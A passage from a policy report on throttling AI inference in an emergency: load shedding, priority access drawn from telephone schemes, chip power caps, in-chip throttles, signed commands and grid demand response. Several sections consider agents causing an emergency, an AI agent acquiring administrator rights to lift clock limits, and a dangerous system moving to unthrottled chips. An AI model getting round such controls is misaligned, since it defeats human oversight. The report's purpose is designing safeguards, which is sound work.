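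A request takes up more memory with every token it generates, which makes it harder to decide how many requests to admit. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) points out that serving systems commonly check only whether a request fits for its next step. In the paper's small example, a replica has 24 units of memory, and each request needs 3 units at first, then 4, then 5. Eight new requests would fit exactly, but one step later they would need 32 units, and the replica would have to interrupt some of them. A provider that has just cut its capacity will have full replicas most of the time, so it should leave enough memory free for the requests it admits to grow.

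Under overload, a replica also needs to change the order in which it handles requests. *Cascade* (2026) describes a scheduler that normally starts with the request that has the least time to spare. Under overload, that tends to be a long request, so the replica works on long requests while short ones expire. The scheduler therefore checks whether each request can still finish in time. For example, a request that needs one second of prefill and must start its answer within nine seconds can't do so if 20 seconds of work are ahead of it, so the scheduler moves it back. The scheduler can also preempt a running stream, interrupting it to free memory for a blocked request. This frees memory quickly, but the interrupted stream may have to process its history again later.

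#### Agents in the middle of a task

Agent sessions can lose hours of work if a throttle cuts them off midway. The agent software usually keeps the session history and can resend it after a refusal, but the session can still lose work if the software stops retrying after a few attempts, or if a login or test machine expires during the wait. A provider can prevent much of this by returning a realistic waiting time with each refusal and by turning away new sessions before interrupting ones already in progress.

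Some older web systems gave priority to sessions already running, but Zhou and colleagues rejected this for WeChat because it favors long sessions. That bias helps ordinary coding agents, but in an emergency caused by agents, it would protect the sessions that responders want to slow. The provider would also need a way to recognize a running session, and a long history already in the cache would be a reasonable clue.

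### A 60 percent cut, worked through

A hypothetical service has 100 units of capacity, all in use. Hospitals use 5 units, consumer chat 35, coding agents 30 and batch jobs 30. An emergency order cuts capacity to 40 units. The table shows three ways to divide them.

| Traffic | Before | Equal cut | Strict priority | Running agents spared, at first | Running agents spared, after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
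| Hospitals | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Consumer chat | 35 | 14 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| Coding agents | 30 | 12 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Batch jobs | 30 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Cutting all requests equally needs no tags, but it is the worst choice for the hospitals. If the provider refuses 60 percent of requests at random, a hospital task that needs three model calls in a row finishes only 6 percent of the time without retries. Allowing up to three attempts per request would turn 100 units of demand into about 255 units of attempts, and the service could still complete only 40. Limiting retries to 10 percent of traffic would hold attempts to about 110 units.

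Under strict priority, hospitals and chat users notice nothing and every agent stops. This is the right choice if agents are causing the emergency. If the cause is a power shortage, the provider might prefer to let running agents finish and accept no new ones. At first, only one chat request in seven would then get through. The last column assumes that half of the agent work has finished after an hour.

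The provider could also reduce the compute each chat answer uses by making it shorter. Cutting length by a third would lower chat demand from 35 units to about 23. With 20 units available after an hour, about 86 percent of chat requests would get an answer, compared with 57 percent at full length.

### Who sets the tag

Shedding by priority depends on honest tags, and customers have an incentive to exaggerate. If the coding-agent companies in the example claimed the hospitals' priority level, they would keep their full 30 units and chat would get only 5. If consumer services also claimed it, 70 units of top-priority demand would compete for 40 units of capacity, and the hospitals could expect only 57 percent of what they need. If batch customers did the same, the result would again be an equal cut for everyone.

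WeChat controls all its own software, but it no longer lets developers adjust priorities for their own services, because the option was hard to manage and led to errors. It now keeps a table of a few dozen important actions, changes it once or twice a year, and gives everything else the lowest priority. In one version of the system, priority depended on the login session, and users found they could log out and back in until they got a higher priority, which added to the load. Agents could start new sessions for the same reason, so priority should be tied to the account.

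Netflix assigns priority tags to requests as they enter its system. Services further along may lower a request's priority but not raise it. Netflix also checks its tags by making selected requests fail. If the failure of a supposedly unimportant request stops viewers from playing an episode, the tag was wrong. An AI provider could do this with its own products, but it could hardly test a hospital's system by making its requests fail, and it can't see what happens after an answer leaves its servers. Mendiratta and Fedorka warn that a malicious user may raise the priority of their own requests, and recommend combining tags with limits on each user.

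Some AI providers let customers buy priority. An older version of Anthropic's documentation, written when Claude Opus 4 was among its newest models, describes three service levels:

| Level | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Priority | Ahead of all other requests, with a target of 99.9 percent availability |
| Standard | The default, served as capacity allows |
| Batch | For work that can wait |

Priority customers commit to a number of input and output tokens per minute on one model version for one to twelve months. Requests beyond that amount normally fall back to the Standard level. Google also sells priority service for its Gemini models.

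Charging for priority discourages customers from falsely claiming that their requests are urgent, because they have to pay for every token they want to protect. But it ranks customers by what they will pay, so an advertising company could come before a small clinic. In an emergency, a provider that drops the lowest-paid priority levels first might also protect the agents that caused the emergency.

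A fixed allowance of top-priority tokens would work better. Google can already set each internal customer's limits separately for every criticality level. If an AI provider did the same, a customer that marked everything as critical would use up its allowance on trivial requests, so it would have a reason to rank its own work honestly. If hospitals in the example could mark all their traffic as top priority and everyone else could mark 10 percent, top-priority demand would reach at most 14.5 units, well within the 40 available. Somebody would still have to decide that hospitals deserve the larger allowance, which the next section discusses.

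The allowance should also cover everything a request sets off. Google's rule that new requests inherit the original's tag makes sense for a web page, which triggers only a limited number of requests. But an agent on a hospital's account might start a thousand sub-agents, all with the hospital's priority. If a cascade began there, the provider would slow it last.

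## Priority access for essential users

Governments have for decades given some callers priority when telephone networks are overloaded. They had to decide who qualifies, how to identify those callers on the network, and what happens to everyone else's calls. An AI provider or regulator would face the same choices before throttling a model that hospitals or utilities use.

### How the US schemes work

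The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS), run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives priority to landline calls. The user dials an access number from any phone, then enters a PIN and the number they want to reach. One of three long-distance carriers checks the PIN, then gives the call priority over ordinary traffic. If no line is free, the call can wait up to 30 seconds for one. It is exempt from the controls carriers use to hold back traffic during congestion. If the PIN check breaks down, the network still lets the call through, according to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2023).

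Wireless Priority Service (WPS) does the same for mobile calls. The carrier enrolls a particular phone, and its user dials *272 before the number. Carriers take part voluntarily. CISA says WPS never interrupts calls in progress, but the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, changed the rules in 2022. *Priority Access FCC R&O and Additional Use Cases* (Das, 2022) reports that WPS may now preempt public communications and that carriers may give priority to data and video as well as voice. Users with a higher priority level go first.

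AT&T operates FirstNet, a mobile network for emergency services that was built around preemption, the ability to displace most regular users. Preemption was among the features that public safety agencies wanted most, according to RCR Wireless News' *NTIA asks FCC to update Wireless Priority Service*.

Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) covers repairs and new lines. Before an outage, an organization must list each circuit it considers essential, obtain a code for it, which takes up to 30 days, and give the code to its phone company. The company must then repair that circuit ahead of others. The rules in force in August 2026, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 64*, also cover some internet-based services. A hospital could get its internet connection repaired early, but that would not give its requests priority at an AI provider.

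### Who enrolls and how many calls get through

Organizations in any of 16 sectors, including energy, health care, banking and commercial facilities, are eligible to join. CISA recommends enrolling executives and media staff as well as every firefighter and police officer. InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private companies, offers WPS to all its members. A point of contact at each organization enrolls its staff, which means that much of the selection happens outside government.

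The government had issued 178,357 active GETS cards by January 2008, according to NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications. CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service* (2019) puts the number of users at more than 375,000. Enrolling many users adds little load to the telephone network, because most people make one call at a time.

CISA designed GETS to complete 90 percent of calls when call volume is eight times the network's normal capacity, and says GETS has consistently met or exceeded that rate in real emergencies. In the first 12 days of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, users completed over 32,000 GETS calls, with a completion rate of 95 percent, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *It's Hurricane Season Again*.

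These rates are probably a fair guide, but nobody outside the scheme appears to have checked them closely. HSToday's *OIG CISA Should Validate Priority Telecommunications Services Performance Data* describes an audit that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general carried out after a complaint about a failed connection. The auditors found that CISA tested the services and that they worked early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They also found that CISA had no adequate way to validate its performance data, so it could have been reporting misleading figures. DHS OIG's *CISA Should Validate Priority Telecommunications Services Performance Data* recommends checking the phone companies' data before combining it. CISA agreed to improve its process, but its officials thought further testing or validation was unnecessary.

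Removing people who no longer qualify is another weak point. GAO's *Emergency Communications* (2009) examined 85 records and found that the agency then running the schemes generally followed its rules on access. It tested whether users lost access when they left their jobs by checking former members of Congress, governors and heads of federal agencies. Those are the easiest departures to notice, and a technician who had left a water company would have been a harder test. Under TSP, a code counts as expired after three years but stays valid until the user revokes it. This protects a hospital that forgets to renew, but the list slowly fills with old entries.

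### The restriction near Aldgate

Under Britain's older scheme for mobile phones, Access Overload Control (ACCOLC), a senior police commander could ask a network operator to restrict its network in a small area to phones with a special SIM card. The cards gave no advantage until someone invoked the scheme. The Cabinet Office's *Towards Achieving Resilient Telecommunications* warned that phones without one would then probably lose access.

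On 7 July 2005, bombs exploded on three London Underground trains and a bus. People made more calls than usual, and the average mobile call rose from 2.5 minutes to 10. Twice as many calls of that length would need eight times the capacity, and mobile networks often had only about 20 percent to spare.

The London Ambulance Service asked for ACCOLC around Aldgate station, where one of the trains had been bombed. The Gold group, the senior officials coordinating the response, refused at 10:30 am. Chris Allison, a Metropolitan Police commander, explained at a hearing transcribed in the London Assembly's *7 July Review Committee* (2005) that not everybody working at the scenes had an enabled phone and that some ordinary calls were still getting through.

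The City of London Police, a separate force, did not know about the refusal and asked the operator O2 to restrict its network. O2 verified the request, but the official procedure did not include checking with the Gold group. O2 closed its network to the public in a one-kilometer area around the station from about noon until 4:45 pm. It estimated that the public lost several hundred thousand attempted calls, and possibly more than a million.

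The police said that the restriction helped, for example by allowing an inspector at the hospital receiving casualties to communicate again. But the London Assembly called it a major flaw that key staff without special phones could not have made or received calls. It presented this as a danger of the scheme and did not identify any responder who was cut off. The timing also weakens the case for the restriction. Ambulance crews had cleared the casualties from Aldgate by shortly after 10 am, nearly two hours before the restriction began. Allison recalled that the mobile system was working again by 1 or 2 pm, well before the restriction ended.

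The UK has since moved to the Mobile Telecommunications Privileged Access Scheme (MTPAS), which also gives responders special SIM cards that improve their access once the authorities declare a major incident. The government's guidance *Telecoms resilience*, last updated in 2019, says that an older British scheme for landlines, which took service away from everyone else, was used very rarely because the consequences of invoking it were "draconian".

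An AI provider should therefore serve registered users first and let others share the remaining capacity. In the earlier example, hospitals use 5 of a service's 100 units of capacity, and an emergency order leaves 40. If 70 percent of the hospitals' work is registered, that work takes 3.5 units. The other 36.5 units can serve about 38 percent of all remaining requests, including those of unregistered hospitals. If the provider served only registered users, the unregistered hospitals would get nothing.

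### A register of essential uses

Telephone planners could assume that emergency officials need to make calls, but planners of AI limits have to establish which organizations need a hosted AI model. The outages of Claude's developer service in early 2026 are not enough to establish this, because their length doesn't show which hospitals, utilities, banks or public bodies lost anything important, or whether their staff did the work by hand.

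Whoever runs the register could ask each applicant what stopped working during a recent outage, how soon that became dangerous and what staff did instead. Some applicants won't know, because they buy software from a vendor and have never asked which model it uses. They would have to find out before registering, which would be useful even without an emergency.

The register should list specific uses rather than whole organizations, just as TSP lists individual circuits. A hospital may need a model to summarize records in its emergency department, but it can write fundraising letters later. Broad enrollment would also take up much more capacity than it does for telephones, because one AI user can run many streams. A company with 5 percent of the world's AI chips could run between about 500,000 and 9 million streams, according to an earlier estimate. If 375,000 people, as many as GETS had in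 2019, each ran two priority streams, they would exceed the lower figure, and at 25 streams each they would exceed the higher one.

Each entry therefore needs an allowance set in tokens per minute. A limit on requests would repeat the problem of the ten-minute phone calls, because one agent request can use hundreds of times as many tokens as a short question.

A few users will become essential only during the emergency, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. When someone urgently needs a new circuit under the Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) program, a designated official certifies that the service is vital. An AI scheme could use a similar procedure, with approvals that lapse after a day or two unless the official renews them.

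The US telephone schemes also offer a sensible model for dividing the work. For TSP, the FCC writes the rules, CISA manages enrollment and the phone companies apply the priorities. If AI providers chose the essential users themselves, they would have a commercial reason to favor large customers.

### Recognizing users behind a software vendor

A hospital's request may pass through a records vendor and a cloud reseller before it reaches the AI provider, which then sees only the reseller's or vendor's account. Giving that account priority would also favor that company's other customers. Providers may know little about the people behind a request. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could not separate users by nationality when it suspended Claude Fable 5 (discussed in a later section).

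GETS offers the better model here. The PIN belongs to the user and works from any phone, whereas WPS and TSP users have to arrange their priority again when they change companies. An AI credential could likewise travel with each request:

1. The register issues the hospital a digital credential for one use, with a priority level and a token allowance.
2. The hospital's system attaches a short-lived version of it to each request, valid for perhaps ten minutes.
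3. The vendor and reseller pass it on unchanged.
4. The AI provider checks it and deducts the tokens from the hospital's allowance.

The vendor usually adds instructions and records to the prompt, so the hospital cannot sign the final text. A dishonest vendor could therefore attach the credential to another customer's request. The credential's short lifetime and allowance limit how much the vendor could gain, and the hospital could compare the provider's count with its own. The credential only needs to carry a code, so the provider wouldn't have to learn the hospital's name.

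Contracts would have to require every company in the chain to forward a hospital's credentials. If one old piece of software stripped them out, the hospital would get ordinary service and might not discover this until an emergency.

### Reserved capacity and tests

An AI provider can often make room for a priority request without interrupting anyone. If a replica runs 100 streams that last 20 seconds on average, a place opens every 0.2 seconds on average. If a second replica runs only five streams that last a minute each, a place opens about every 12 seconds, well within the 30 seconds that a GETS call can wait. But if ten priority requests arrive together at the second replica, the last one waits about two minutes. A reserved share of capacity is mainly useful for such bursts. In quiet periods the provider could let batch jobs use it, since it can interrupt them with little harm.

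The capacity reserved for essential uses should be a fixed amount, because a percentage would shrink as total capacity was cut. If registered uses need 8 of the normal 100 units, they would take a fifth of the capacity left after a cut to 40. A cut to 5 would leave too little for all of them, so the register also needs priority levels, like those in the Wireless Priority Service (WPS).

A performance target for AI has to be stricter than the one for telephones. A caller whose call fails can redial, but by the earlier calculation, most coding sessions would fail if each request had a 90 percent chance of success. At 99.9 percent, about 98 percent of sessions with 16 model calls would finish without retries.

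CISA encourages frequent test calls, and the London Assembly recommended regular checks that senior officers had the right phones. An equivalent test for AI would throttle a hospital's ordinary requests for ten minutes, at an agreed time with staff standing by, to see whether registered requests still get through the vendor's software. Someone other than the provider should measure the results, given what the inspector general found at CISA. The tests should also check whether credentials still work for people who have left or uses that have ended.

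### When the essential user's agent is part of the failure

An AI agent with priority access can act by itself, whereas a priority phone call carries one person's words to another person, who decides what to do. The agent may also be one of those that caused the emergency, because its model could be faulty or an attacker could have taken over the hospital account it runs under.

Two features of GETS would be dangerous to copy. Its calls are exempt from restrictive network controls, but an essential user's agents should remain subject to monitoring and to limits on what they may do. GETS also lets calls through when the PIN check fails. On a telephone network, this leads at worst to some undeserved priority calls, but an attacker who disabled an AI scheme's checking system could give every agent priority. If the checking system fails, the provider should fall back on its last verified list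 and the allowances in it.

For each use, the register could record whether the AI can act without a person's approval, and what should happen to that use when agents cause the emergency. The entries below are hypothetical.

| Use | Acts without approval | In an ordinary shortage | If agents are causing the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing records for emergency doctors | No | Served first | Served first |
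| Translating calls to an emergency line | No | Served first | Served first |
| Dispatching a power company's repair crews | Yes | Served first | Suggests actions, and a dispatcher approves them |
| Blocking suspicious bank payments | Yes | Served second | Stops, and the bank's fixed rules take over |
| Writing a hospital's fundraising letters | No | No priority | No priority |

This arrangement would keep most of the benefit for doctors and callers while preventing the agents from starting new work. It depends on honest entries, since a vendor could describe an agent as a summarizing tool. The provider can partly guard against this by refusing tool calls on credentials registered for text alone. It should also be able to suspend a single credential within minutes, and have the phone number of someone at the organization who can switch to the fallback.

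Priority access does not help if the model is unsafe, because it would keep the faulty model running where mistakes do the most harm. Essential users then need another model or a way of working without one. *Telecoms resilience* recommends several layers of fallback for communications and warns that untested backup power invariably fails when needed. Even well-maintained generators fail between one time in 70 and one time in 200. A hospital that has never run its software on its backup model should expect a much higher failure rate.

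## Slowing the chips with power caps, clock limits and firmware

Rate limits, load shedding and priority access run in the AI provider's software, so they depend on the provider cooperating and the software still working as intended. A company that rents its data center to an AI developer usually can't see individual requests or set rate limits, but it may be able to control how fast the chips run. Slowing the chips would also help if an attacker had taken over the provider's serving software. However, chip limits apply to every customer alike, and the most common one, a power cap, often barely slows a language model.

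### How a chip trades power for speed

The cores that do a GPU's arithmetic advance in steps timed by a clock. On Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, the clock can run at up to 1,980 MHz, or 1.98 billion steps a second. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the power that the switching circuits use follows roughly this relation:

dynamic power ∝ voltage² × frequency

Power therefore falls faster than speed. If the clock slows by 20 percent, which allows the voltage to fall by 10 percent, dynamic power drops by about 35 percent, because 0.9² × 0.8 is about 0.65. Adjusting the two together is called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling.

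Operators can slow a chip with a clock lock, which fixes the speed of its compute cores, or a power cap, which sets a limit in watts. Under a power cap, the chip's control software lowers the clock only when consumption would exceed the limit. Large cloud companies already use caps routinely, because they often install more chips than their power supply could run at full load and must contain the rare peaks.

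### Why a power cap may not slow decode

In decode, the compute cores spend most of their time waiting for data. An H200 can do about 206 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but generating a token for a single stream needs only about one operation per byte. Slowing the clock therefore mostly reduces the waiting time and leaves the token speed almost unchanged. The waiting cores also draw little power, so a power cap may have no effect.

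In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested power caps from 280 to 700 watts and compute clocks from 390 to 1,980 MHz on an H200 rated at 700 watts. They ran five models of about 4 billion parameters each. The group works in Erlangen, Germany, and this Ma is not the Princeton engineer who studies throttling.

| Decode work | Power drawn | Speed lost under a 280 W cap | Speed lost at 780 MHz |
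|---|---|---|---|
| One stream, 1,000-token answer | 150–215 W | Under 2% | About 1% or less |
| 32 streams, 1,000-token answers | Up to 292 W | Under 3% | About 1% or less for most models, 4% for one |
| Large batch, answers of 16,000 tokens or more | Up to nearly 700 W | Up to 44% | More than 5% for models of the usual design |

With one stream and a short answer, lowering the cap from 700 to 280 watts reduced one model's actual power draw from 215 watts to 211. Clock locks saved more energy, but they hardly slowed this kind of work either. Three of the models kept their speed even at 390 MHz, about a fifth of the maximum. Power fell by only about a third at that setting, because much of a chip's consumption doesn't depend on the compute clock.

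Generating long answers in large batches makes the chip draw much more power, because each step has to read a growing cache for every stream. The power cap then forces the clock down. Agents with long histories also have large caches, so a cap may slow them more than it slows short chats. That would help in an emergency caused by agents, but the effect on agents is extrapolated from small models on a single chip.

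Prefill is limited by arithmetic, so a slower clock slows it directly. Under a 600-watt limit, the H200 ran the main prefill calculations at 1.5 to 1.6 GHz and the equivalent decode calculations at about 1.83 GHz, which suggests the limit was already slowing prefill. *GreenLLM* (2025) notes that conventional power managers don't distinguish between the two phases. A cap could therefore delay a user who submits a long new document while hardly affecting an agent whose history is already in the cache.

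So an operator who cut the power limit by 60 percent could lose almost no output or nearly half of it, depending on the work. Caps may slow commercial services more than these experiments suggest, because Ma and colleagues used a software mode that left the chip idle for more than half the time in short runs, and they tested batches of at most 32 streams. Anyone planning to use a cap as a brake should first measure its effect on the actual service. If the aim is only to save electricity, the small loss of speed is an advantage (the next section covers cuts requested by grid operators).

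A provider that still controls its serving software can slow inference more predictably by making the scheduler wait between token steps. If each pass over the model takes 25 milliseconds, every stream gets 40 tokens a second. Adding a pause of 225 milliseconds after each pass reduces that to 4 tokens a second, regardless of which hardware bottleneck limits the chip.

#### How easily administrators can undo a cap

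An operator can lock an Nvidia chip's clock with one command, and anyone with administrator rights can unlock it with another. This is acceptable when a data-center owner is slowing its own machines, but it is a serious weakness against a tenant with administrator rights on rented servers, or an AI agent that has acquired those rights. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could remove the clock limit if it reached the machines running the model.

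The limit is harder to lift if it is set through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that can work without the main operating system. The owner can deny tenants access to the controller and keep it on a separate network. But the owner's staff could still lift the limit, so the arrangement wouldn't satisfy a government that distrusted the owner.

### Throttling memory inside the chip

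The Princeton proposal, published in July 2026, would put the throttle in the chip's circuits, out of reach of software. Ma, Forzani, Malek and Wentzlaff looked for controls that slow language models sharply but have little effect on other programs. They modeled Nvidia's A100 in Accel-Sim, which simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, and cut various resources in steps to one-eighth of normal or raised delays to eight times normal.

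The four controls they chose all restrict memory on the chip. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast store that all the cores share. The fourth acts on what Nvidia calls shared memory, a smaller store inside each core. The table gives the performance loss at the deepest cut. The number of extra flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, roughly measures how much circuitry each control would add to a chip.

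| Control | What it does | Prefill loss | Decode loss | Time to settle, in clock cycles | Extra flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Stops part of the cache from accepting new data | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 | 5,120 |
| L2 delay | Holds each request before the cache handles it | 3% | 80% | Not measured this way | 10,680 |
| L2 response rate | Spaces out the cache's replies | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 | 10,400 |
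| Shared-memory access | Lets fewer sections reply at once | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 | None |

Each control needs very little extra hardware. According to the paper's summary, each takes fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, though the detailed figures for two of them are slightly higher. A flip-flop uses a few dozen transistors at most, and an A100 has about 54 billion.

The controls also act quickly. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, 5,000 cycles take about 3.5 microseconds and 80,000 take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds for the longer period, which is probably an error because it doesn't match the paper's own cycle count. The L2 size control is the slowest to settle because data already in the blocked part of the cache stays usable until other data replaces it.

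None of the four slows both phases much, so an operator would need at least two, such as L2 size for prefill and L2 delay for decode. Combining controls that act on the same phase is less predictable. If two controls worked independently, the fractions of performance they leave would multiply:

performance with both ÷ normal = (performance with A ÷ normal) × (performance with B ÷ normal)

If their effects multiplied, two controls that each halve performance would leave a quarter of it. In the simulations, most pairs left more than this because one bottleneck hid the effect of the other, but a few left less. For example, shrinking the L2 cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory at the same time does extra damage to prefill.

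#### Effects on other work

Ma and Forzani tested the controls on six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. Most slowed far less than the language-model calculations. The main exception was a physics-style simulation that also relies on shared memory. Switching off compute cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

They set clock controls aside for the same reason, although some had large effects. In the simulation, cutting the main-memory clock to an eighth reduced decode performance by 68 percent. The clock locks tested in Erlangen left memory at full speed, which helps explain why they had so little effect on decode.

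This selectivity separates language models from other software, but it can't separate a hospital's request from an attacker's when both are in the same batch. The provider would have to move essential users to their own replicas before applying the throttle. Suppose a service has 100 equally busy replicas, hospitals use 5 of them, and an emergency order limits total output to 40 percent. The provider could run those 5 at full speed and slow the other 95 to about 37 percent.

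#### How far to trust the simulation

These performance losses all come from simulation, since nobody has built a chip with the controls. The study doesn't cover detection, so the throttle would also depend on an outside signal or on a detector that doesn't yet exist. The A100 dates from 2020, but newer chips have the same kinds of memory, so the general pattern may well hold, though the percentages could change.

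The L2 delay might slow an agent by considerably less than 80 percent. In the simulated decode runs, each stream had at most 4,096 tokens of history, and attention, the calculation in which the model uses that history, took up only a small part of the time. Attention was much less sensitive to the delay than the rest of decode, and it would take a larger share of each step with the 70,000-token inputs typical at Ant Group.

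The claim that software can't get around the throttle is more convincing. An AI system could rewrite its programs to use less of the restricted resource, but the simulated programs were already highly optimized and partly adapt to the available hardware. It would be easier to move the work to an unthrottled chip.

### Signed commands and expiring licences

A government or manufacturer that wants to slow chips remotely needs them to accept only its commands. Ma and Forzani suggest checking the commands with public-key cryptography, as earlier designs for built-in kill switches do. The government or manufacturer keeps a secret key, and the chip contains the matching public key. The sender writes a command such as "run at half speed until noon tomorrow", adds the chip's identity and a serial number, and signs it with the secret key. The chip checks the signature, then checks that the serial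 number is higher than the last one it accepted. Without the serial number, someone could record an old command to restore full speed and resend it during an emergency.

Such a command works within moments of arriving, but an operator can block it by disconnecting the chip from the network. An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid signed licence, and slows down if nobody renews it. The chip needs a clock that the operator can't turn back, or a counter if the licence covers a fixed amount of computing instead of a set period.

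The licence period determines how quickly refusing renewals slows the chips. If licences last 30 days and expire on different dates, refusing all renewals would slow about a thirtieth of the chips each day. One-hour licences would work fast enough for many emergencies, but a million chips would make about 280 renewal requests a second, and a failure of the licensing service could slow every chip within an hour. A sensible design would use signed commands to slow chips quickly, and licences of a week or two to slow any chips that stop receiving commands.

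Firmware, the low-level software stored on a device, could enforce the limit. It can use the chip's existing power and clock controls, so manufacturers could in principle add a throttle to some chips already in use through an update. But an operator could refuse the update, and a flaw in the firmware might let someone disable the limit. A throttle built into the circuits would be harder to remove, but only new chips could have it.

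#### Who should hold the key

Anyone holding a master key could slow every chip that accepts it, so the key would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign governments. A thief could disrupt hospitals and competitors, or lift a legitimate throttle during an emergency. Ma and Forzani criticize full-chip shutdown as a single point of failure, and a throttle with one master key has a milder form of the same problem.

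Splitting control reduces the risk. The system could require signatures from three of five holders, for example the manufacturer, two government agencies, a cloud company and an independent body. Waiting for three people to respond at night could delay the brake by minutes, so one duty officer might be allowed to impose a mild throttle that ends after an hour. A longer or deeper throttle would still need three signatures.

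The chip could also enforce a minimum speed. If no command could slow it below half speed, someone with a stolen key could do much less damage, but the throttle would be too weak for some emergencies. I would accept that weakness in the first version, because an operator can still switch off its own machines when half speed isn't slow enough.

#### How many chips lack the feature

Almost all AI chips now in use probably lack a secure throttle that an outside authority could control. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave controls inside chips a low rating, which means that not even working prototypes existed. A year later, Ma and Forzani still described such mechanisms as largely policy proposals.

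Rapid growth in capacity would reduce the share of older chips fairly quickly. If every new chip had a throttle from a certain date and no older chips retired, the older chips would still provide 38 percent of capacity after one year and 15 percent after two, using Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. Either share is more than enough to matter if a dangerous system can choose where it runs.

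The nearest existing product, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, only reports information. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting AI chips to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). A program on each server sends Nvidia read-only data, and newer chips can also prove their identity cryptographically. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It could help responders find chips, but the operator would still have to slow them.

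### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on chip security, the Chip Security Act, also deals with location, because its purpose is to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. The delay before the reply limits how far the chip can be from the server.

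Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

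The act would not create an emergency throttle. Representative Bill Huizenga, one of its sponsors, offered a version for the House defense bill in June. Under that version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), nothing in the act directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and a remote throttle would hinder capability. The amendment also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply its rules to chips inside the United States. Eastland reports that the bills attached to the defense package changed very little in the final negotiations, so these restrictions probably remain.

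They make sense for a law against smuggling. Foreign customers would have good reason to avoid American chips that the US government could slow at will, and Huizenga's text lets the department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness. For an emergency brake, though, excluding domestic chips leaves a large gap, because American AI companies run many of their models in the United States.

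The act could still help in an emergency because it would let the department keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, so officials would know which operators to call. The department would also have to study how stronger security mechanisms affect performance, whether they introduce new vulnerabilities, and how much it would cost to disable them at scale. Its first report on those questions would be due within two years of the act becoming law, and Congress would need the same information before deciding whether to require a throttle.

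## Cutting data-center power through grid demand response

When electricity runs short, grid operators can ask or order large users to cut consumption. Under demand response, a user agrees to do this when asked, usually in return for payment or a faster grid connection. Data centers now use enough power to matter to these schemes. In an AI emergency, the grid operator could act without relying on the AI company's software or cooperation. But it controls only the electricity that enters a site, and the site's operator normally decides which computing to slow.

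### From the operator's signal to fewer tokens

Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, describe how software made by the company Emerald AI carries out a cut:

1. The grid operator or utility sends a signal with the size of the cut, its start and duration, and how fast power must fall and rise again.
2. The site's software sorts jobs by how much delay their owners accept, and chooses which to slow.
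3. It caps the chips' power or pauses jobs. Some versions also give a job fewer chips.
4. Meters on the chips and server racks show whether power has fallen far enough, and the software adjusts.
5. When the event ends, the site raises its power gradually, so that postponed work doesn't create a new peak.

Token output falls only if the site slows inference. Suppose a 100-megawatt site uses 50 megawatts for training, 20 for batch inference and 30 for live inference, and the grid operator asks for a 25 percent cut. The site can take all 25 megawatts from training and produce as many tokens as before. Even if it spreads the cut evenly, token output may fall by much less than a quarter, because a power cap often barely slows decode.

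Whether a data center can refuse a power cut depends on the arrangement. Under voluntary demand response, it can choose whether to join the scheme and offer a reduction. With an interruptible connection, it gets power sooner or more cheaply in exchange for letting the utility cut its supply before other customers'. In a compulsory disconnection, the grid operator orders the cut whether or not the site agreed.

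### Field trials

The first field demonstration on an AI cluster took place at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs cut its power by 25 percent for three hours on May 1 and again on May 3, 2025, during peaks in local demand. Each time, power took 15 minutes to fall and 15 minutes to rise again.

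The researchers put every job in one of four tiers. The strictest allowed no slowdown, and the others let jobs lose an average of up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their speed. The software slowed or paused training, fine-tuning and batch inference, but did not touch real-time inference. In one of the four mixes of jobs, 14 of the 32 servers ran jobs in the strictest tier. If all servers drew equal power, the other 18 had to cut theirs by 44 percent to reduce total power by 25 percent. Every job stayed within its limit across 33 experiments, though the researchers had measured each job's behavior in advance.

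Later trials tested faster cuts and live-style inference.

| | Phoenix | London | Virginia and Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 256 A100 | 96 Blackwell Ultra | 80 H100 at each site |
| Cut | 25% for 3 hours | About 30% within 40 seconds; 10–40% for 2 to 10 hours | 375-watt limit per GPU in Virginia for 3 hours |
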